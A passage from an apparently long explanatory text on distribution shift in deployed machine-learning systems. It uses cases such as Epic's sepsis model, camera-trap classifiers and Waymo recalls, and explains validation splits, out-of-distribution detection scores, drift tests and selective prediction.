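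Suppose the difference is 40 points for the narrowest model. If it falls to 20 and then to 5 as the other training becomes broader, models are learning to handle tasks that their data do not cover, as those who trust in scale expect. If it stays near 40 until the developers add sliding puzzles, and then disappears, broader training works only by covering each kind of task in turn. Chollet and Watson's account predicts the second result, and Patel's emphasis on data would fit it too. To test Lee's explanation, the developers could add a withheld task that depends on other people's reactions and train some models on a simulation of it. Lee would expect those models to do well in the simulation and much worse with real people.

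Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. *MemoReason* tests models on matched tasks with familiar and unfamiliar content, but it does not control what the models trained on. ARC-AGI-3 has new environments but no matching familiar ones. Fang and colleagues controlled the training pictures, but only for small image models. To do the same for the largest language models, a company would have to remove a subject, including every passing description of it, from trillions of words and pay for several very expensive training runs. Smaller models would be affordable to train, but people who expect general ability to appear only at large scale could reasonably reject a negative result from such models.

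## Failures in deployed systems and the tests that look for them

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing about a model's inputs and keep the rest the same, but a real deployment usually changes several things at once. If a system does worse in deployment than its developer reported, distribution shift is only one possible explanation. The system may have had the fault all along, or the people who checked it may have counted different answers as correct than the developer did.

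### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records company, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis by regularly scoring each patient's risk. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

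External validation means testing a model on data from a place, time or instrument that its developers did not use to build it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model developed by Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

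Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used official diagnostic criteria, while Epic had relied on billing codes, so the same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

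The model may also have relied on a cue that arrives too late to be useful. In a later study of 77,000 adults, Michigan researchers calculated the AUC from scores at different stages of a hospital stay. It was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs that doctors were already worried, such as tests and antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Doctors order blood cultures everywhere, so the same weakness could have been present even at the hospitals where Epic built the model.

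Among nine hospitals, the model also did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, later applied one definition of sepsis at four health systems. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differing definitions cannot explain that range. Distribution shift has therefore probably contributed to the model's poor results, but these studies do not show how much of the original gap at Michigan it explains.

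The 2026 study focused on Epic's second version, which each hospital adjusts using its own past patient records. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Epic had also changed the type of model and responded to earlier criticisms, so the improvement may not come from local adjustment alone. Even so, when each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis.

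### Animals at new camera sites

Ecologists photograph wildlife with cameras triggered by passing animals, and use image models to identify the species. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a network trained on more than three million such pictures from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on pictures from those studies, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region.

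The 36% is the worst of several results. The same network was 91% accurate on pictures from Canada. A companion network that only had to decide whether a picture contained an animal was 91% to 94% accurate on pictures from other continents. The developers found the drop by testing on outside data and published it with the model, so users had a warning. But people often do not notice that a model has failed until it has done extensive damage, according to a researcher quoted in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*.

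Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of this kind and found that performance fell by 6 to nearly 70 percentage points on pictures from outside the training data. This is probably because the camera never moves, so a model can learn the scenery behind the animal. In one study, accuracy at identifying animals rose from 57% to 95% when researchers cut the animal out of its background. Models trained on pictures from many places also did much better at new sites, which supports this explanation. A single reviewer selected and coded the studies with some help from AI, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

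Of all the cases here, this one has the best evidence for distribution shift as the cause. Researchers measured accuracy on the same task with correct labels in both settings, and removing a suspected cue restored much of the performance. However, the cue-removal experiment used a different system from the network whose accuracy fell to 36%, and that network may have had other difficulties. For example, a new site may have species that the model has no category for. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated identification in Colombia, notes that a model may assign such an animal to the most similar category it has.

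### A missile detector that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

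The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers on the new data, and the 25% was its accuracy on the same data, a gap of about 65 points. Simpson gave no accuracy for the original conditions, so his remarks don't show how far accuracy fell.

Simpson blamed the training data, and distribution shift is very likely the cause. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. The change was probably larger than the "subtle tweak" Defense One called it, because a missile has a very different outline from above than from the side. The failure may therefore be better evidence of narrow training data than of brittleness to small changes. The program was also an experiment, and the test exposed the fault before anyone relied on the program.

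### Driverless cars at gates and roadworks

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A year earlier, the US road-safety regulator had opened an investigation and listed seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the regulator of nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its own safety processes had already identified the problem. It had installed new software in every affected vehicle by 26 December 2024, months before the recall.

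The recall document does not show that distribution shift caused the collisions. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, and reported no underlying cause. A failure to detect an unusual chain would suggest shift, but a bad decision after detecting the chain might not. The document also omits the number of gates that cars passed safely, so readers cannot calculate how often the software failed or tell whether it had ever performed better.

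Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in July 2026 after some of its cars drove into closed sections of freeway. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

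Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the May incidents: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first fits distribution shift well, because the layout of temporary signs and cones varies from site to site. Giving hazards the wrong priority could also happen on a familiar road. The new software addresses both problems, so we can't tell from its release which mattered more. There is more reason to suspect distribution shift here than in the collisions with gates, but it remains unconfirmed.

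### Splitting data by site, time or device

A camera trap may take hundreds of pictures of the same clearing. If developers split the pictures at random, some go into the training data and others into the test set, and a model can answer correctly by recognising the clearing. Developers can prevent this by keeping all pictures from one camera on the same side of the split. They can group data by hospital, scanner or month in the same way.

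One detector in Alsini's review scored 96% on a split that let related pictures into both the training and test sets, and 26% in the field. Of the 201 studies, 62% tested beyond the training data: 61 held out whole sites, 39 tested on another dataset, 15 held out a later period and 9 held out cameras within a site. That share has shown no upward trend since 2020. Of the remaining studies, 61 used only a random split and 16 reported no numerical test of generalisation.

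Epic had data from three health systems, so it could have held out each one in turn, training on the other two and testing on the one left out. This might have shown how much the model's performance varied between hospitals, as a similar comparison did in the pneumonia study. It would probably have missed the model's reliance on blood cultures, because doctors at all three systems would have ordered them. The Air Force could have held out one viewing angle, provided it had labelled data from at least two. For Waymo, holding out a city would have helped only if the recordings from that city included closed ramps or chained gates.

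A split by site also shows how little a large dataset may reveal about the next site. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues had 227,091 patient encounters, which fixed the second version's AUC at each health system to within about 0.01. The four values were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation s of 0.046. Suppose that these systems, and a fifth, are random draws from a bell curve. A 95% prediction interval for the fifth is

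mean ± 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/4)

where 3.18 is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution for four observations. This gives a range from 0.71 to above 1, the highest possible AUC. More patients at the same four systems would hardly narrow it. More health systems would.

WILDS, a public collection of ten datasets first released in 2020, provides splits of this kind. One dataset tests animal recognition on images from cameras not used in training, and another tests tumour detection on tissue slides from a hospital not included in training. Shared splits let researchers compare training methods under the same shift. TableShift, a more recent collection, does this for data in tables. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve TableShift datasets. Each has a variable, such as region or source of hospital admission, that separates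 familiar records from unfamiliar ones.

These collections are useful for choosing between methods, but a good score on their held-out hospital does not show how well a model will do at another. General benchmarks are even weaker guides. In a comparison of 46 image models on three ecology tasks, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the tasks was below 0.25 among models with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

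### Stress tests by subgroup and by corruption

An average can hide a weakness in one group of cases, so testers also calculate results separately for each group. Sometimes the most revealing groups are defined by timing rather than demographics. Testers could have found the sepsis model's weakness just by separating the scores it gave before a blood culture was ordered from those it gave afterward. At Michigan, counting only the earlier scores lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.53. This check used scores the software had already produced, so Epic could have run it before release without finding a new hospital to test in.

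Wong and colleagues also checked the second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. Such checks need enough cases in each group. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, only 30 of the 1,850 stays with sepsis involved Asian patients. If the model catches 60% of cases, the standard error of that rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, for Asian patients, compared with about 1 point for all 1,850 stays.

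Testers can also damage inputs deliberately. For photographs, they commonly add blur, noise or snow, but records have different faults. Leest and colleagues damaged tables in several ways. They hid one field in half or all of the records, or a group of related fields in a quarter or half of them. They also replaced recent activity totals with ones that were a week or two old, and changed how software had coded categories. Similar tests of the sepsis model would show what happens when a laboratory result arrives late or a hospital renames a drug.

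Corruption tests only reveal weaknesses to the kinds of changes testers make. Blurring or darkening oblique pictures of missiles would not have exposed the Air Force program's trouble with overhead views, because neither changes the camera angle. Testers could instead have used artificial overhead images. For animal recognition, the most informative change would have been to replace the background but not the animal. Waymo could have simulated closed ramps with signs and cones in many positions, but someone would first have had to think to test them.

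### Stating where a system may be used

A developer can list the conditions in which a system has passed its tests and prevent its use in any others. Engineers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. The domain typically includes types of road, weather and speed.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo changed its cars' approved scope of operation, using weather controls and maps to bar them from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The change, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), applied to 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall.

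The car had detected the water, so it had not failed to recognise an unfamiliar input. The restriction still worked around the fault, and Waymo could apply it within a day because it required no retraining. Such a limit works only if someone can tell when it applies. A company can mark planned roadworks on a map, but not cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago.

Restricting a model to stated conditions also leaves some users without the help they expected. For the second version of the sepsis model, Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases began under those conditions. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 69.9%).

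O'Shea-Wheller and Murray ask researchers to publish their test pictures and the conditions in which they expect a model to work. An ecologist could then check whether the pictures resemble those from the planned site. If the testers in the Air Force test had been told that the program was trained only on oblique views of single missiles, they would have ruled out the second sensor, or at least expected poor results.

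### Silent trials on live inputs

In a silent trial, a model runs on live inputs, and software stores its predictions without anyone seeing or acting on them. Testers later compare the predictions with what happened. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial uses data in the form and order in which they arrive. A patient's final record, for example, may include a blood result that was not yet available at the time of the prediction.

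Running a model without showing its alerts also prevents it from influencing its own test. In the 2026 sepsis study, a case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, among other conditions. An alert from the new version could prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The original version's later scores could not have this effect, because the hospitals had stopped showing its alerts and ran it only in the background.

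A hospital could use a silent trial to choose its alert threshold before the first alert, because these hospitals needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60% of cases. An ecologist can run a similar trial by continuing to label pictures by hand for a season and comparing those labels with the model's.

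Rare failures are harder to find this way. Waymo's two groups of collisions with gates and chains total 16 in about two years, or one every 46 days on average. At the same rate, a trial with a tenth as much driving would have one about every 15 months. To have a 95% chance of at least one, the trial would have to run three times that long, or nearly four years. Testers can shorten the trial by looking for near misses or by driving towards gates on purpose, but they have to know that gates are worth testing.

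### Estimating accuracy without new labels

The correct answers needed to measure a deployed model's accuracy often arrive late. A bank may not learn for months whether a borrower will default, and a subscription service has to wait to see which customers leave. In the meantime, engineers often watch for changes in the inputs, but Leest and colleagues note that these changes correlate only weakly with drops in performance. Several methods instead use old labelled data to estimate how accurate a model is on new, unlabelled inputs.

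The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy is to average its confidence. On the Air Force program's new data, this would have given about 90%, when the true accuracy was about 25%.

Importance weighting avoids the model's own confidence. It gives more weight to old examples that have become more common. If P(x) is how often input x occurs in the labelled reference data and Q(x) is how often it occurs now, then

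estimated accuracy = average of [Q(x) / P(x)] × [1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong]

where the average is over the reference data. This works under covariate shift, when each input's correct answer is as likely as before.

A hypothetical music service shows how a model can fail after deployment. In its labelled data, 80% of users are active, and 10% of these cancel. The other 20% are inactive, and 60% of these cancel. The model predicts that inactive users will cancel and active users will stay, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. A month later, 60% of records show no activity.

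If users really have lost interest, and each group cancels at the same rate as before, the model's accuracy is now 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60%, or 72%. Importance weighting gives the right estimate by assigning active users in the old data a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and inactive users a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3.

But suppose that nobody's behaviour has changed, and a software fault has disconnected half of all users from their listening history, leaving the system to fill the gaps with zeros. Now 60% of users seem inactive, but only 20% are. The model predicts that the other 40% will cancel too, and it is right about only 10% of them. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. Importance weighting still gives an estimate of 72%, because the observed inputs are the same in both situations.

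Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the change is a fault in the records and people's behaviour is the same as before. It pairs new records with old ones so that the total difference within pairs is small, then gives each new record the old one's label. In the example, it correctly gives 52% after the software fault, but it also gives 52% when users have lost interest.

Leest and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated both kinds of change in data from a real music-streaming service. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses cancellations or gives false alarms. The table gives the average error in each estimate of F1.

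| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, the best of the three estimates was the one that assumed no change. The two changes may have partly cancelled each other out.

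They propose logging more about how software produces the inputs, such as whether each user's record connected to the listening data, how old a stored total was, or which version of a program calculated it. Engineers then reproduce the observed fault in the old labelled data, run the model on the damaged records and compare its answers with the known labels. They also weight those records to match the current mixture of users, using only fields that the fault did not affect. The test is counterfactual because it shows how the model would have done on the old records if the present fault had affected them.

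The same procedure can help engineers decide what to repair. They rerun the test with one fault removed, and the difference between the two results is the estimated gain from fixing that fault. In the invented example, reconnecting the listening data would raise accuracy by 32 points, from 52% to 84%. If the model barely used the missing fields, the gain would be close to zero, even if many records were missing.

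The experiments covered the TableShift datasets and three sets of records collected over time, with six types of simulated fault. Accounting separately for population changes and faults in the records generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gains from repair. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified the fault and had the necessary logs, so the results do not show how well the method works when engineers misidentify the fault.

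Logs cannot supply the correct answers for a new kind of input. Importance weighting works only if the old data cover every kind of case that now occurs. If a kind never appeared, P(x) is zero for it and the weight is undefined. The method could estimate the effect of a hospital having more cancer patients if the reference data included enough of them, but not the effect of encountering an animal absent from every labelled picture. It would also fail if similar users began to cancel for a new reason, such as a cheaper rival, because the relation between their activity and the correct answer would have changed.

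### Can anyone test for the unforeseen?

All of these tests depend on someone's choice of sites, groups, faults or conditions. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that for a sufficiently complex task, no test set can include everything that will vary in use. A single animal species, for example, can appear at countless distances and angles, against different backgrounds and alongside other species.

Tests based on past failures may miss new ones, as Waymo's incidents at roadworks illustrate. After the April incidents in Phoenix, the company could write tests for closed ramps and the signs that mark them. In California in May, its cars drove between cones from a neighbouring lane, a manoeuvre that tests based only on the Phoenix incidents might not have included. Waymo can now write tests based on the California incidents too, but the next failure may again take a different form.

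O'Shea-Wheller and Murray propose testing each model on data from the place where people intend to use it, and they recommend online tools that let users run a published model on their own labelled pictures. Nobody has to list what makes a site unusual, because pictures from the site already contain its backgrounds, lighting and animals. The test can also be small. Thirty pictures from different moments and cameras would be enough to tell a model with 97% accuracy, which should get about 29 right, from one with 36% accuracy, which should get about 11. Thirty would be far too few to distinguish 97% from 93%.

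Their conclusion that most current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside very narrow tasks is stronger than the evidence requires. Alsini reports that some models trained on pictures from many places have passed demanding tests at hundreds of new camera sites. A test across many sites can therefore help users decide which model to try first, and a local test can then show whether it works for them.

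Local tests use only past data, which may not match later conditions. Alsini found that even models for fixed cameras lose accuracy as the vegetation changes, so results from a spring test may not hold in autumn. Local tests are also unlikely to include events as rare as a chain across a road. They do lower the risk of failures that are common at a new site, including the largest drops in animal recognition and the wrong alert threshold for a hospital. Repeating the tests after a change of season, equipment or software extends that protection but requires more labelling each time.

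Hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using its original sepsis model.

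## Recognising unfamiliar inputs in operation

Ecologists judge the health of a river partly by counting the small animals that live in it. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a program for sorting these animals that was about 90% accurate on the 54 kinds in its training data. But the United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and samples can also contain leaves and rubbish. The program labels everything as one of the 54 kinds, even a leaf. A rough estimate in 2011 was that a detector set to wrongly flag 20% of familiar specimens would also miss 20% of unfamiliar ones. Dietterich considered the program unusable until someone solved this problem.

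Out-of-distribution detection judges one input at a time and flags those unlike the training data, while drift monitoring checks whether the inputs as a whole have changed. If a laboratory buys a camera that makes every picture slightly yellower, no single picture looks strange, but a thousand of them together differ clearly from last year's.

### Four ways to score a single input

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability, with a low value taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula:

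p_k = e^ℓ_k / Σ_j e^ℓ_j

This formula depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. The energy score keeps that information:

E = −log Σ_j e^ℓ_j

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. In this invented example, the highest probability is the same for both pictures, but the energy differs:

| Picture | Logits for deer, horse and dog | Highest probability | Energy |
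|---|---|---|---|
| A deer | 12, 5, 3 | 99.9% | −12.0 |
| A house number | 7, 0, −2 | 99.9% | −7.0 |

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, explains the difference with a short derivation. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the highest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher highest logit and a lower energy, so the two differences partly cancel. A developer can compute the energy from an existing classifier without retraining it.

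Dietterich suggests that familiar inputs produce larger logits because a network learns features that respond to useful parts of the objects in its training data, and a new kind of object activates fewer of them. When he blurred the objects in pictures of new categories, the features that lost activation were mostly ones that had raised the top logit. If he is right, the network detects a lack of familiar parts rather than the presence of strange ones, so it would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, and it might raise a false alarm for an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

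Another approach measures distance in the model's internal features, usually the list of numbers z that the network computes just before the logits. The developer calculates the average feature list μ_c for each class c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

To calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance for uncorrelated features, a detector divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 4, a difference of 4 in the first adds 16 to the score, while a difference of 6 in the second adds only 2.25. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from the input to the closest training examples.

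How well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how it measures distance. Dietterich describes an experiment with 80 familiar and 20 new categories in which two general-purpose outlier detectors, applied to a network's features, did no better than guessing. A possible reason comes from another experiment, in which training had pulled the familiar classes away from the centre of the feature space, while most new images stayed near it and so were not outliers.

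The last kind of score measures how much several models trained from different starting points disagree. Suppose five networks choose between cat and dog. For a blurred picture, each gives cat a probability of 59%. For an unfamiliar animal, three give cat 95% and two give it 5%. The average is 59% in both cases, but the networks disagree only about the animal. One way to measure this disagreement uses entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, here in bits. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The result is 0 for the blurred picture and 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.69 bits for the unfamiliar animal.

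Five networks need about five times the computation of one. They can also agree on a wrong answer, because models trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut.

### Accuracy of detectors

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. It is the probability, given as a percentage, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

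AUROC does not show how many false alarms a detector raises at a particular threshold, so researchers also report a false-positive rate at 95%, written FPR@95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Other papers use the same name for the reverse, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

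The two can differ greatly. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC is 91%. A threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs also flags 61% of familiar ones, while a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 25% of unfamiliar ones. Real detectors can also have a good AUROC and a poor error rate. *Catalyst* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91.28% and an FPR95 of 58.33% for the highest-probability score on CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

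Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, and the table shows AUROC for five of them. "Near" datasets are hard to tell apart from the familiar one, often because they contain similar objects, while "far" datasets are easier to tell apart from it.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
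| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH, which trims the features first | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best in every case, and a method's performance also depends on the network. Hassan et al. (2026) report in *DAVIS* that the energy score had an FPR95 (lower is better) of 53.0% on one ImageNet network and 80.5% on another. On the second network, simply using the highest class probability did better, at 67.1%.

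Newer classifiers and detectors do well on some older tests, but Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a much harder one from 655 ImageNet validation pictures whose objects belong to none of the 1,000 categories, such as a tropical fish that someone had labelled an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, and reported the best result for each test set. Their figures are the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

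| Unfamiliar pictures | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| Hardest of the older sets | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in use, because a user would have to choose one before knowing which suits the inputs. But most unfamiliar inputs should be easier to detect than the new pictures, which had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet.

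Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which compare a picture with written names. They used a language model to produce about 19,600 names of things similar to ImageNet's categories, so that a picture could match one of those instead. The best model still accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar objects as familiar. When it was given the correct names of those objects, it accepted only 6.0%. This shows that it could tell the objects apart, but nobody can list the right names before the objects appear.

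The usual tests overstate the benefit of training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a simple linear detector to familiar and unfamiliar pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 98.9% on new pictures from the unfamiliar dataset used in training and 91.7% on a dataset it had never seen. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the figure fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that used no unfamiliar data. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single number on a separate validation set did not cause this problem.

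The tests also leave open what a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar categories and counted any alarm on them as false, because a blurred dog is still a dog. The AUROC of most detectors on near datasets fell by more than 10%, and that of the highest-probability score on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. However, the classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures also fell, from 76% to 54%, when the new pictures were added. An alarm on a blurred dog is useful if the classifier would have called it a cat, so a developer who wants to catch errors should test the detector on errors as well as on new categories.

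### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as a medical test can when few patients have the disease. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of familiar ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

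In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

The detectors in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests would do worse. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector on NINCO catches 83.1% of its unfamiliar pictures. If 1% of inputs were like those in NINCO, about 14% of that detector's alarms would be right. For pictures like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the figure would be under 7%.

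### Monitoring a stream of data

Many inputs together can reveal a change that no single input shows. If the average brightness of photographs rises by a fifth of a standard deviation, one photograph gives almost no evidence of the change. The average brightness of 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the same rise is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

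A two-sample test formalises this comparison. It measures the difference between a reference sample and a recent one, then calculates how often a difference at least that large would occur if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of the two samples that fall below each possible value and takes the largest gap. Suppose that 40% of last year's photographs and 55% of this week's have a brightness below 100, and that this is the largest gap. With 500 photographs in each sample, a gap above about 8.6 percentage points occurs by chance less than 5% of the time, so a gap of 15 points raises an alarm. With 50 in each, the threshold is about 27 points, so the same gap does not raise an alarm.

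A test on very large samples detects many changes that do not matter. With a million photographs in each sample, it can detect a gap of 0.2 points. Running many tests also adds false alarms. If engineers check 100 unrelated fields every day at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms a day. They can reduce these by requiring stronger evidence for each field.

The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, measures the size of a change instead of the evidence for it. Engineers sort a variable into bins and compare the reference share p_i of each bin with its recent share q_i:

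PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

Here is an example for a lender's applicants:

| Income | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means a minor change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this change is moderate. These limits do not show how much accuracy the model has lost. The index also ignores changes within a bin, and it is undefined if a bin is empty in one sample. If engineers calculate it separately for income and age, they will miss a change in which young applicants become richer and old ones poorer while the share of applicants in each age and income group stays the same.

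### Changes that inputs cannot reveal

Monitoring inputs alone cannot reliably detect concept shift, in which the correct answer to an input changes. If the inputs keep the same distribution, any calculation on them gives the same range of results as before. A monitor that raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will therefore also raise one in only 5% of weeks with concept shift. Monitoring the model's answers or confidence does not help, because the model computes both from the inputs.

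A concept shift may coincide with a change in the inputs. For example, a new kind of fraud may change which payments are fraudulent and also involve unusual amounts, which a monitor could detect. But checking whether the correct answers have changed requires obtaining some of them.

Engineers need many labelled answers to detect a small change in a model's error rate. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A sample of 100 labelled answers would contain 7.5 errors on average instead of 5, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers need roughly 540 labelled answers. If they label one input in 20, the model will have processed nearly 11,000 inputs by then.

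### Answering only some inputs

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when its answer is likely to be wrong. The developer chooses a score, such as the highest class probability, and a threshold below which the model abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers are more often right, raises precision.

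*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data a developer needs to certify a minimum precision. Suppose the target is 90%, with at most a 5% risk of certifying a model that misses it. The developer fixes the threshold and collects fresh labelled inputs that pass it. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of no errors in 29 answers would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so 29 right answers out of 29 are enough. If any answers are wrong, the developer needs more of them, but the calculation is similar.

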